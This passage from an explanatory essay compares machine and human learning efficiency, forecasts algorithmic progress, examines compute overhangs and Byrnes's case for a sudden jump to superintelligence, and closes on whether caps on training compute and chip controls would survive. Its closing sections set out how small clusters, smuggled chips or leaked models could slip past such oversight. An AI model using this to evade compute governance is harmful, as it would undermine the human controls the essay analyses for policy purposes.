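4. But in a run of 10^25 FLOP, the saving is only 10,000 / 2.2³, or about 900. The new methods therefore still need about 10^25 FLOP, ten times a human lifetime.

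The gain seems to be four orders of magnitude for someone building the most capable model possible, but only about three for someone trying to reproduce a fixed ability with little compute. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that all the progress from 2012 to 2023 may have improved efficiency by a factor of only about 20 at 10^16 FLOP, compared with 3,400 at the scale of 2023's models.

The evidence on this effect is mixed. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, the source of the threefold estimate, leaves it out of its main formula. When Ho and colleagues allowed for it, the fitted changes were tiny, and a version with only this kind of progress predicted new data about as well as a version with no progress at all. But Gundlach and colleagues may have understated the effect. They treat mixture-of-experts designs as a constant twofold saving, while Forethought's *Notes on Implications of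 Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which that saving grows with compute, reaching sevenfold in one and 20-fold in the other.

The best guide to when the gap might close is how quickly compute has fallen, either for a fixed ability or in runs of a fixed size. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), Hernandez and Brown found that matching AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, took 44 times less compute by 2019. The table compares this with other measurements and projects when each trend would reach a 10,000-fold saving.

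| What researchers measured | Time for efficiency to double | Years to save 10,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers, as training runs grew | 9 months | 10 |
| Matching AlexNet | 16 months | 18 |
| Language models, as training runs grew | 7 months | 8 |
| Language models, with compute held at 10^18 FLOP | 13 months | 14 |
| Matching GPT-2's loss | 9 months | 10 |

The two middle rows are Forethought's calculations from the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper. Even the 13-month figure depends almost entirely on the switch to transformers, which can't happen again. The last row comes from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which reports a 700-fold improvement between 2019 and 2026. That figure measures training time, so it may include better use of the chips. Byrnes's breakdown of nanochat, which matches GPT-2 on tests, implies only about 40 times fewer operations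 over the same seven years. At that pace, a 10,000-fold reduction would take 17 or 18 years.

For a 10,000-fold gap, a wait of 10 to 18 years therefore fits the evidence better than the four years implied by tenfold progress a year. Recent progress may be faster than these measurements suggest, because they mostly leave out post-training. Hernandez and Brown also argue that efficiency may improve faster before a machine first shows an ability than afterwards, because the ability would have taken an astronomical amount of compute with much older methods. This faster early progress could bring the first machine with the ability sooner, but it doesn't help close the gap once that machine exists.

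Working at a smaller or larger scale could also help. Filtering training text seems to be most useful in small runs, so its benefits might grow as developers reduce compute. Forethought points out that larger experiments may reveal methods that can't be noticed at today's scale.

### Better teachers or better learners?

Distillation requires someone to train a large model first. If a model trained with 10^28 FLOP then taught an equally good one that needed only 10^24, the gap could appear to close suddenly, even though the first model had still taken 10^28 FLOP to train. Epoch AI makes the related point that if nobody has trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP, distillation can reproduce the most capable model's abilities with less compute, but it doesn't let another run of 10^25 FLOP exceed them.

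Excluding every saving that depends on a teacher would be too strict, though. Children learn from adults, and the 10^24 FLOP of a human lifetime doesn't include the computation in their parents' and teachers' brains. A student model trained on explanations that a person could also learn from is in a similar position, but one trained on its teacher's exact probabilities for every token gets far more detailed help than any child does.

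Better text raises a similar problem. Patel and Han's experiments give yearly savings of 1.51-fold from data and 1.24-fold from model designs. If only the designs count as better learning, a 10,000-fold gap would take 43 years to close. If the comparison is of operations, the data gains count too, but they may not last. Most of the collections that Patel and Han tested are selections from the same archive of web pages, and the gains from selecting within a fixed archive are limited.

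Developers have also improved data by paying experts to demonstrate their work. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that this becomes harder once machines match the best people, because there is nobody better to copy. To produce a better example than any it had seen, a machine would have to spend compute thinking for a long time. Forethought expects this to slow progress but not stop it, since checking an answer is often easier than finding one.

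### How much better than a brain could a learner be?

If the brain is close to the best possible learner, progress should slow down as machines approach it. Forethought thinks the limit is another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude away, for these reasons:

| Reason a machine could learn more efficiently | Possible gain |
|---|---|
| Brains get too little experience for their size | 10 to 100,000 times |
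| Experts spend only a small part of their lives learning what their job needs | 3 to 10 times |
| Teaching material could be far better | 3 to 300 times |
| Biology limits how a brain can compute | 3 to 100 times |
| Some people's brains work much better than others' | 3 to 10 times |
| Evolution may have missed better learning algorithms | 3 to 30 times |
| People can share what they know only through language | 3 to 10 times |

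The biological limits include slow signals and synapses that change using only nearby information. Unlike a transformer, a brain also can't use one set of connection strengths in several places at once.

The low figures multiply to about 10^4 and the high ones to about 10^14. Forethought cut the upper product to 10^10 because it seemed extremely high and some gains might overlap. The first row contributes the most, but its figure shrinks if people have a better learning algorithm. Without that row, the product runs from about 700 to 10^9. The last row is mainly about how well a team works together, so it arguably doesn't belong in a comparison with one brain.

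Forethought says these figures involve a fair amount of guesswork and exceed any saving on record. The largest it found was a hundredfold reduction over three years in the compute needed to match GPT-2. But that is a saving for a fixed ability, while Forethought's 4 to 10 orders of magnitude describe how much more a machine could achieve with the same compute. Forethought doesn't claim anyone could train a human-level machine with 10^10 times fewer operations than a brain uses.

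One critic asked why better data should give at most a 300-fold improvement rather than a three-million-fold one, since known physical limits hardly constrain the figure. The critic also worried that readers would mistake the formal presentation for evidence. One of the paper's authors replied that the numbers came partly from guesses by people with relevant expertise, and agreed that the range for better learning algorithms, which stood in for every improvement nobody had thought of, was especially ungrounded.

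Another reader thought the room for improvement was smaller, because people spend at least a tenth of their first ten years, or one year, learning how the world works, and evolution has already made much of that learning efficient. If that year can't be shortened, better schooling could shorten a 30-year education by at most a factor of 30.

### Will progress slow down?

Fortunately, the distance to the limit makes little difference to when machines would reach the brain. Forethought's model assumes that, for a given growth in research effort, progress slows steadily and stops at the limit. If L is the number of orders of magnitude to the limit and progress starts at tenfold a year, closing a gap of 10,000 takes

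L × ln(L / (L − 4)) years.

If the limit is 4 orders of magnitude beyond the brain, L is 8 and machines would reach the brain's learning efficiency in 5.5 years. If the limit is 10 orders of magnitude beyond the brain, L is 14 and they would take 4.7 years. Without any slowdown, they would take 4 years.

Progress may be much less smooth. In the reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues, the switch from LSTMs to transformers accounts for 72% of the improvement from 2012 to 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale. If closing the gap takes another invention of that size, the average rate since 2012 is of little use for predicting when that invention will come.

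Past rates also depended on companies employing more researchers and running more experiments every year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* notes that steady progress has required ever more research in industries from farming to semiconductors. The machine in Forethought's calculation could supply that research. Forethought's central guess is that it would make software progress eight times as fast at first, which would cut the eight-year wait at 3.2-fold a year to about one year. This would break with the present trend. The speedup would be smaller if progress depends on larger training runs, and Forethought's 2026 article suggests that holding training compute constant might halve the rate.

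### There is no single human level

The calculation also treats human ability as one target. Its gap of 10,000 applies to one imagined machine that does AI research. AlphaGo Zero learned Go with far fewer operations than a brain performs in a lifetime, so no gap remains for Go. No figure exists for learning a job over several months, because no machine can yet do this as well as a person.

Even that machine might not learn from as little data as a researcher does. Forethought expects AI to match a company's human researchers while still needing much more data than they do to learn something new. The AI would make up for this by being faster, more numerous and more knowledgeable. On this view, machines would become as sample-efficient as people only after AI had been improving itself for some time.

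Slow learning could itself delay those improvements. Today's models understand transformers partly because they trained on millions of articles and programs about them. A method that an AI invented last week would have no such literature. The AI could write papers about it, but Forethought points out that a few wouldn't be enough for a learner that needs many varied examples.

### What would give a date for data efficiency?

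Training compute can fall while the amount of data stays the same, so none of the dates so far are estimates of when machines will need as little data as people. The amount of data needed could also fall far more slowly than compute. If the 3.7-fold saving from better designs reduced the text needed by a factor of 1.9 over six years, a 30,000-fold gap in words would take about 95 years to close at the same pace. That is a poor forecast, because companies were not trying to save text during those years. Entrants to the NanoGPT Slowrun were trying to save text and improved much faster, but most of their gain came in the first few weeks.

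To forecast a date, researchers would have to choose a test that people also take and track each year the least data any method needs to reach the human score. They would need to count everything the model learned from, including the data used to train any teacher model. The Slowrun has no human score because it measures how well models predict web text. The BabyLM grammar test has one, but grammar is only a small part of what a child learns from language.

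Orhan's 2022 estimate that object recognition would take a million to a billion years of visual experience is closer to what we would need for a forecast. One estimate can't show a trend, but others could repeat the experiment with newer algorithms. If the requirement halved every year, it would fall to 30 years of experience sometime between 2037 and 2047.

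## What would happen if machines suddenly learned as efficiently as people?

A single discovery could close the gap in learning efficiency between machines and people at once, rather than gradually as in forecasts based on trends. Its effects would depend on whether it saved computation as well as data.

Suppose a machine must learn from 10^13 words, using 10^15 operations per word, before it can do a person's job. The table compares two discoveries that would each cut the number of words by a factor of 10,000.

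| | Words needed | FLOP per word | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the discovery | 10^13 | 10^15 | 10^28 |
| Discovery that saves only data | 10^9 | 10^19 | 10^28 |
| Discovery that saves data and computation | 10^9 | 10^15 | 10^24 |

If machines needed less data but just as much computation, companies could train them for work with few examples, such as diagnosing a rare disease or following one firm's unwritten habits. But training would still take 10^28 FLOP, so no more companies could afford it. The winning methods in the NanoGPT Slowrun are slightly worse than this scenario because they use more total computation than training on extra text would.

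A machine that saved both data and compute would be a learner much like a person, whose brain performs about 2.8 × 10^15 operations per word. Many more organisations could then train such a machine, and the largest companies could train thousands on chips they already own.

### Hardware waiting for software

A compute overhang, or hardware overhang, is hardware that a better algorithm could exploit at once. The idea predates today's language models. In *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, Shulman and Sandberg (2010) examined the argument, made by Moravec and others, that cheap computers as powerful as a brain would soon lead to humanlike AI.

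Sandberg's summary of their talk, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), argues that if computing power is what holds AI back, the first human-level AI will need about the largest computer anyone can afford, which leaves no spare hardware for copies. If software is the obstacle instead, hardware will keep improving while researchers look for the right program. Once they find it, they can immediately run many copies, or run a few very fast. Salamon (2011) made the same point about speed.

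Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) reports that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two and a half years. At that rate, if software that learns as efficiently as people arrived 25 years after a brain-sized computer became affordable, the same money would buy about 1,000 such computers.

Shulman and Sandberg concluded that human-level AI would arrive early and fairly smoothly if hardware was the obstacle, or late and abruptly if software was. Sandberg noted, as evidence that it was software, that hardware had improved a billionfold since 1970 without a comparable improvement in AI. Progress since then has looked more like the hardware-limited case, because companies train their best models with about as much computing power as they can get. But an algorithm that needed far less computing power would turn the chips they already have into an overhang.

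In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argued for building advanced AI sooner because a shorter wait would leave less of an overhang and make the change slower. Byrnes replies in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* that the overhang is already too large for this to help.

### A human upbringing in seven hours

Take a data centre with 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, but it spends much of its time waiting for data, so suppose it delivers 4 × 10^14. One upbringing of 10^24 FLOP would then take

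10^24 FLOP / (100,000 × 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s) = 25,000 seconds,

or about seven hours. A company that had planned a training run of 10^28 FLOP could pay for 10,000 upbringings instead. It could teach each learner a different profession, or try 10,000 variations of the method and keep the best one.

The company could also spend the whole budget on one learner. Training it on as many words as Kimi K2, with as many operations per word as a brain performs, would take about 3 × 10^28 FLOP. Large data centres would therefore still be useful, because a system trained in one could learn far more than any person.

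The compute for a single upbringing would be cheap. A commenter on Byrnes's essay *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) put the price of 3 × 10^23 FLOP at about $200,000 and expected it to fall to about $30,000 within five years. At the 2025 price, 10^24 FLOP would cost less than $700,000.

The data centre in the example is no longer unusually large. The largest data centre reached the capacity of 100,000 H100s in September 2024, and Epoch AI finds that the record has doubled about every seven months. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's total capacity at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, counting other chips by their peak speed relative to an H100.

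That total has since grown a lot. Epoch AI estimates that it tripled during 2025, so about 10 million of the 15 million H100-equivalents were new that year. The capacity sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. At that rate, sales in 2026 would add some 25 million and bring the total to roughly 40 million. The table assumes that each H100-equivalent delivers 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s and that one copy running at human speed needs 10^15 FLOP/s.

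| Hardware | FLOP/s | Time for one upbringing | Copies it could run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s | 4 × 10^19 | 7 hours | 40,000 |
| World total, start of 2026 | 6 × 10^21 | 3 minutes | 6 million |
| World total, end of 2026 (rough) | 1.6 × 10^22 | 1 minute | 16 million |

Sixteen million copies would be less than 1% of the world's workforce. They could still have a large effect if their owners used most of them for AI research, or if a trained system needed far fewer operations per second than a brain, as language models do.

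### Why it would take longer than seven hours

These times include only arithmetic, not the delay in sending results between chips. To fit a billion seconds of experience into 25,000 seconds, the learner would have to process experience 40,000 times as fast as a person. If it took 100 steps for each second of experience, and each step depended on the one before, it would have to finish a step every 250 nanoseconds. A signal in a glass fibre travels about 50 metres in that time. Chips at opposite ends of a large data centre could not exchange results that quickly, so 100,000 of them could not run one such learner at full speed.

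Training more slowly avoids this problem. At 100 times human speed, training would take about four months and need only 250 chips' worth of arithmetic, so the data centre could train 400 learners at once.

Developers of language models avoid processing all the text in sequence by having many copies of a network process different parts at the same time and then combining what they learn. Training might be harder to divide this way for a machine that learned like a person. If 1,000 copies split one upbringing between them, each would get less than 12 days of experience, and much of what people learn depends on what they learned before. For example, people need to learn fractions before they can start on algebra. Copies would do better if they combined their learning every few minutes instead of waiting until the end, but nobody knows how well this would work with a learning method that hasn't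 been discovered yet.

Memory could also be a limit. Storing one 16-bit number for each of the brain's 10^14 synapses takes 200 terabytes, which would fill 2,500 H100s with 80 gigabytes each. The 250 chips that could do the arithmetic would hold only a tenth of the network. In his exchange with Byrnes, Jacob Cannell estimated that training would need about 1,000 chips because of memory, even if it needed far fewer for arithmetic.

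The learner would also need experience to learn from. Children ask questions and drop things to see what happens, and a recording can't respond to them. A robot in a real kitchen can interact with its surroundings, but physical processes such as boiling water can't be sped up 100 times to match a faster learner. Most of a fast upbringing would therefore have to take place in text and simulated worlds, and the 10^24 FLOP doesn't include the computation needed to run the simulations. Ten thousand separate upbringings would need about 300,000 years of such experience.

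Together these obstacles might turn hours into months. They would not bring back the 10^28 FLOP.

### Byrnes's case for a sudden jump

Byrnes expects a change even more extreme than the worked example. In *Foom & Doom 1* he argues as follows:

1. The human cortex shows that a much better learning algorithm exists. It consists of about 100 million similar units, starts out largely without knowledge, and can learn anything from farming to rocket design. The instructions for building it fit in the genome, so the algorithm can't be extremely complicated.
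2. Language models don't use this algorithm and will never become able to run a large project, such as founding a billion-dollar company, without human help. (He states this as a belief and doesn't argue for it.)
3. The measured relation between compute and performance in language models therefore doesn't apply to the new method. Judging by how much computing the brain seems to do, about one gaming graphics card would be enough to run a human-level system at human speed, and also to train it from scratch.
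4. Once the new method does anything impressive, getting from there to superintelligence will take very little research, perhaps 0 to 30 person-years. By superintelligence he means AI that works things out much better and faster than people in nearly every field.
5. The jump will therefore take two years at most, and a single training run might cover all of it. It doesn't depend on AI improving itself.

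The fourth step is the most unusual. Byrnes notes that in *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast based on language models, AI does millions of person-years of research to make the same progress. He attributes the difference to how the two kinds of system learn. A language model becomes useful early by imitating what people wrote, but then has trouble going beyond it. A brain-like system would have to work everything out for itself, as AlphaZero did with chess, so it would look useless for most of its development. By the time it understood as much as a person, nothing would stop it from learning more.

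He compares this with children who grow up without hearing or seeing a full language. In Nicaragua, deaf children created a new sign language with its own grammar. He expects that a language model trained on no grammatical text would never produce any.

Byrnes's figures for training are lower than the usual estimate of lifetime compute. He expects the new method to need about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, a thousandth of the compute used to train GPT-4. He has in mind Nvidia's RTX 4090, which performs at most 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s and so would need more than seven years to finish the training. In a note he says that training on one card might take many months, and that he really expects researchers to use something like ten H100s for a couple of weeks. Ten H100s would deliver about 5 × 10^21 FLOP in two weeks, or 1/200 of lifetime compute.

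Part of the difference comes from his view that 10^14 FLOP/s, a tenth of Carlsmith's central estimate, is more than enough to match a brain. The rest requires machines to learn with even less computation than people do, which he thinks is possible because people spend much of their lives on things a developer wouldn't care about. "One gaming card" is therefore best read as a claim about the scale of hardware. Even if training takes 10^24 FLOP, 50 times his estimate, a few hundred data-centre chips could do it in months.

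### Where Byrnes thinks he might be wrong

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes lists reasons why a gaming PC might be too weak by a factor of 1,000 or more. He thinks the most likely reason is that researchers will miss one of the brain's principles and make up for it with scale. The next most likely, in his view, is that he has overlooked something.

He also worries that he has misunderstood memory. If every synapse matters, a machine might need 10 to 100 terabytes. His first upper limit for what a brain stores was 10 gigabytes, which an RTX 4090 could read from its memory 100 times a second. He later raised the limit to 100 gigabytes, but the card holds only 24. He stands by his conclusion, which now requires people to store much less than 100 gigabytes or the machine to keep some of its knowledge outside the card.

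A less likely possibility is that researchers will find a needlessly complicated version of the algorithm, such as a detailed simulation of neurons, and not notice which small part is essential. In that case, he expects somebody to simplify it within about three years.

He accepts that very profitable technologies rarely go undiscovered for years after they become possible, but he points to exceptions such as wheels on suitcases and the original Bitcoin. In 2025 he guessed that the new method was probably 5 to 25 years away. He expected language models to help researchers find it only in the way that ordinary tools like search engines and code editors do. If the models can do more of the research themselves, the discovery could come sooner.

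### Would a weaker version come first?

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, replied to Byrnes that a new method would probably work badly at first. Early versions might need 1,000 times as much compute as a human brain uses in a lifetime to match top experts, and closing that gap would take time. He expects that, more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card, somebody will use a much larger cluster to train a system that automates a big part of AI research.

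A thousand lifetimes is 10^27 FLOP, about twice as much as the largest known training run used. In Greenblatt's view, the companies that already have the largest data centres would therefore benefit from the new method first, and everyone else would have some warning.

He also doubts that a simple idea leads to quick results. One could explain the core of modern language models in a 30-page guide, but getting them to work as well as they do took years. And developers could combine the new method with imitation of human text, even if the brain doesn't learn that way. That would make early versions more useful and the change more gradual.

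Greenblatt's other evidence comes from games. He estimates that AlphaZero gained two to four standard deviations, measured across human Go players, for every tenfold increase in compute. Going from a skilled player to one far better than any person would then take 30 to 300 times as much compute. For AI in general he expects only 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase around the level of the best people. The same distance, about 5.5 standard deviations, would then take

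10^(5.5 / 1.2) ≈ 40,000 times

as much compute. A developer with a large overhang could supply that quickly, but a small group with ten chips could not.

Byrnes answered that early versions can exist unnoticed, because a system missing some essential part wouldn't do anything that language models can't already do. He thinks adding imitation would impair learning. For example, Alice would learn less if she automatically repeated whatever Bob said in the same situation than if she stopped to ask what he meant.

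He compared today's language models to the Go programs that came before AlphaGo, which played fairly well but used the wrong approach. Greenblatt pointed out that this comparison suits his own view better, because it suggests that language models will automate a lot of work first, and that a better method will then use vast computing resources to overtake them over a year or two.

Another commenter argued that evolution improves things in small steps, so each part of the brain's algorithm must have been useful when it appeared. On this view, there may be 20 separate ideas to discover, each of which makes a machine somewhat smarter. Someone else replied that engineers copying a finished brain might not find the parts in a useful order. If you copy a modern steam engine one piece at a time, it may not run until you add the last piece.

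Greenblatt's view fits the history of machine learning better. DQN needed 500 times as many frames as EfficientZero to do roughly as well on Atari games, and GPT-2 took about 40 times as many operations as nanochat. In both cases the inefficient version came first and attracted attention. Byrnes could still be right if a new method is useless until it is nearly complete, but he has no example of a learning algorithm that went from useless to superhuman at everything with so little further work.

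### Does saving data have to cost computation?

The 2026 LessWrong post that tries to explain away the data gap objects to Byrnes for different reasons. It attributes most of the gap to unfair comparisons, small networks and known techniques that developers haven't yet combined, which leaves little reason to expect an undiscovered algorithm. Most of these techniques reduce the need for data by using more computation, as when an agent practises inside a world model or a language model writes new text from old. The post therefore concludes that training a human-level system will probably take at least 1,000 times as much compute as the best consumer card can provide.

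A trained model can be much smaller than the one a developer needs for training, so it might run on a consumer graphics card. But it probably couldn't improve itself much there, because learning continuously would again take a lot of computation.

In the comments, Byrnes said he thinks brains are much more sample-efficient than existing algorithms, but that this isn't the main reason for his low estimate, which starts from how much computing the brain does. The post's argument is therefore strong against anyone who infers from the data gap alone that training could take little compute, since today's methods for saving data don't necessarily save compute. It is weaker against Byrnes, because if a brain performs 10^14 or 10^15 operations per second, it is itself a learner that needs little data and only moderate computation.

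The two sides may also be closer than they seem. A thousand RTX 4090s running at full speed would perform 10^24 operations in less than five months, so the post's minimum is about what a machine as efficient as a person would need. According to the post, the real figure is likely higher, and progress may require even more compute than companies use now. But needing 1,000 times the compute of a gaming card would not by itself keep training out of reach of a medium-sized company.

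### The missing ingredient as a reason for delay

Yarrow Bouchard, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, draws nearly the opposite lesson from the data gap. Nobody knows how to make machines learn as efficiently as people, so Bouchard infers that human-level AI is not close. Byrnes doesn't see a contradiction, since both think present methods lack something fundamental. They disagree about how soon someone might find it and how worried people should be in the meantime.

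Neither conclusion follows from the gap. Its size shows how much a better algorithm could save, but not how hard the algorithm is to find. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* supported the slower view by pointing out that neuroscientists have long studied the brain without discovering how it learns. Someone replied that researchers have only recently been able to afford experiments with as much compute as a brain uses in a lifetime, so earlier failures may be weak evidence about the next decade. Still, the same person thought this reason alone shouldn't raise the chance of human-level AI within ten years above about 25%.

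Bouchard also assumes that machines need to be as data-efficient as people to do human work. According to the LessWrong post, they don't, because a company can train a model once and run it many times, so automation can be profitable even if the model needs 100 times as much data as a person. Bouchard's argument is most convincing for jobs in which each workplace is different and the worker has to keep learning for months, because a company can't spread the cost of that training over many copies.

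### Would limits on large data centres still work?

Governments can regulate AI through chips because the largest training runs need many of them in one place. Epoch AI found that five companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and several governments already impose requirements on models trained with more than a set amount of compute.

Such rules would still work if a discovery reduced only the data needed for training, because training would take at least as many operations as before, but a discovery that also cut training to 10^24 FLOP would undermine them. At 100 times human speed, 250 H100s could do the arithmetic for one upbringing in four months, and the world had enough chips for 60,000 such clusters at the start of 2026. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought the equivalent of about 660,000 H100s into China despite American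 export controls, enough for more than 2,600 clusters.

If memory rather than arithmetic determined the minimum number of chips, a cluster would need ten times as many, and inspectors would be more likely to find it. If Byrnes is right, inspectors would have almost no chance of finding it. He expects tens of thousands of people or groups to be able to train a superintelligence. By January 2023, shops had sold about 130,000 RTX 4090s, mostly to people with gaming PCs.

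Forethought discusses a draft international agreement that would cap training runs at 10^24 FLOP, the usual estimate of a human brain's lifetime compute. The drafters assumed that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, so they also wanted to restrict research on algorithms. Forethought argues that this restriction may be less necessary than they thought, because many past improvements helped mainly in large runs and would do less under a cap. But this reasoning is based on the history of language models. Since a brain's lifetime compute fits within the cap, the cap could not stop anyone who had an algorithm as efficient as the brain's.

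Another plan, *AI 2040*, would let training runs grow to 10^32 FLOP by 2035 while slowing research on algorithms. Forethought doubts that this would work, because methods that help most at large scale become easier to notice as experiments grow. The plan would also create a large compute overhang. If someone found a method that needed only 10^24 FLOP, the compute for a single 10^32 FLOP run would be enough to train 100 million systems with it. In 2010 Sandberg suggested the reverse, slowing hardware progress if software seemed to be the obstacle, but he doubted that anyone would want to.

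Rules on research would be harder to enforce than rules on chips. Byrnes thinks the most important research consists of small experiments that researchers publish freely, and that governments have little hope of controlling it. He adds that limits on training may not last even if training needs a huge data centre, because someone will eventually leak or steal a trained model, and adapting it takes far less compute than training a new one.

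Running many copies of such an AI would still take large data centres. If each copy needed 10^15 FLOP/s, a group with 250 H100s could run about 100 at human speed, while a company with a million could run 400,000. Limits on large sites would therefore reduce AI's effect on the economy and slow further research. They would do less to stop a small group that wanted to cause harm. Byrnes thinks one or a few AIs with the scientific ability of John von Neumann could probably create and release a new pandemic.
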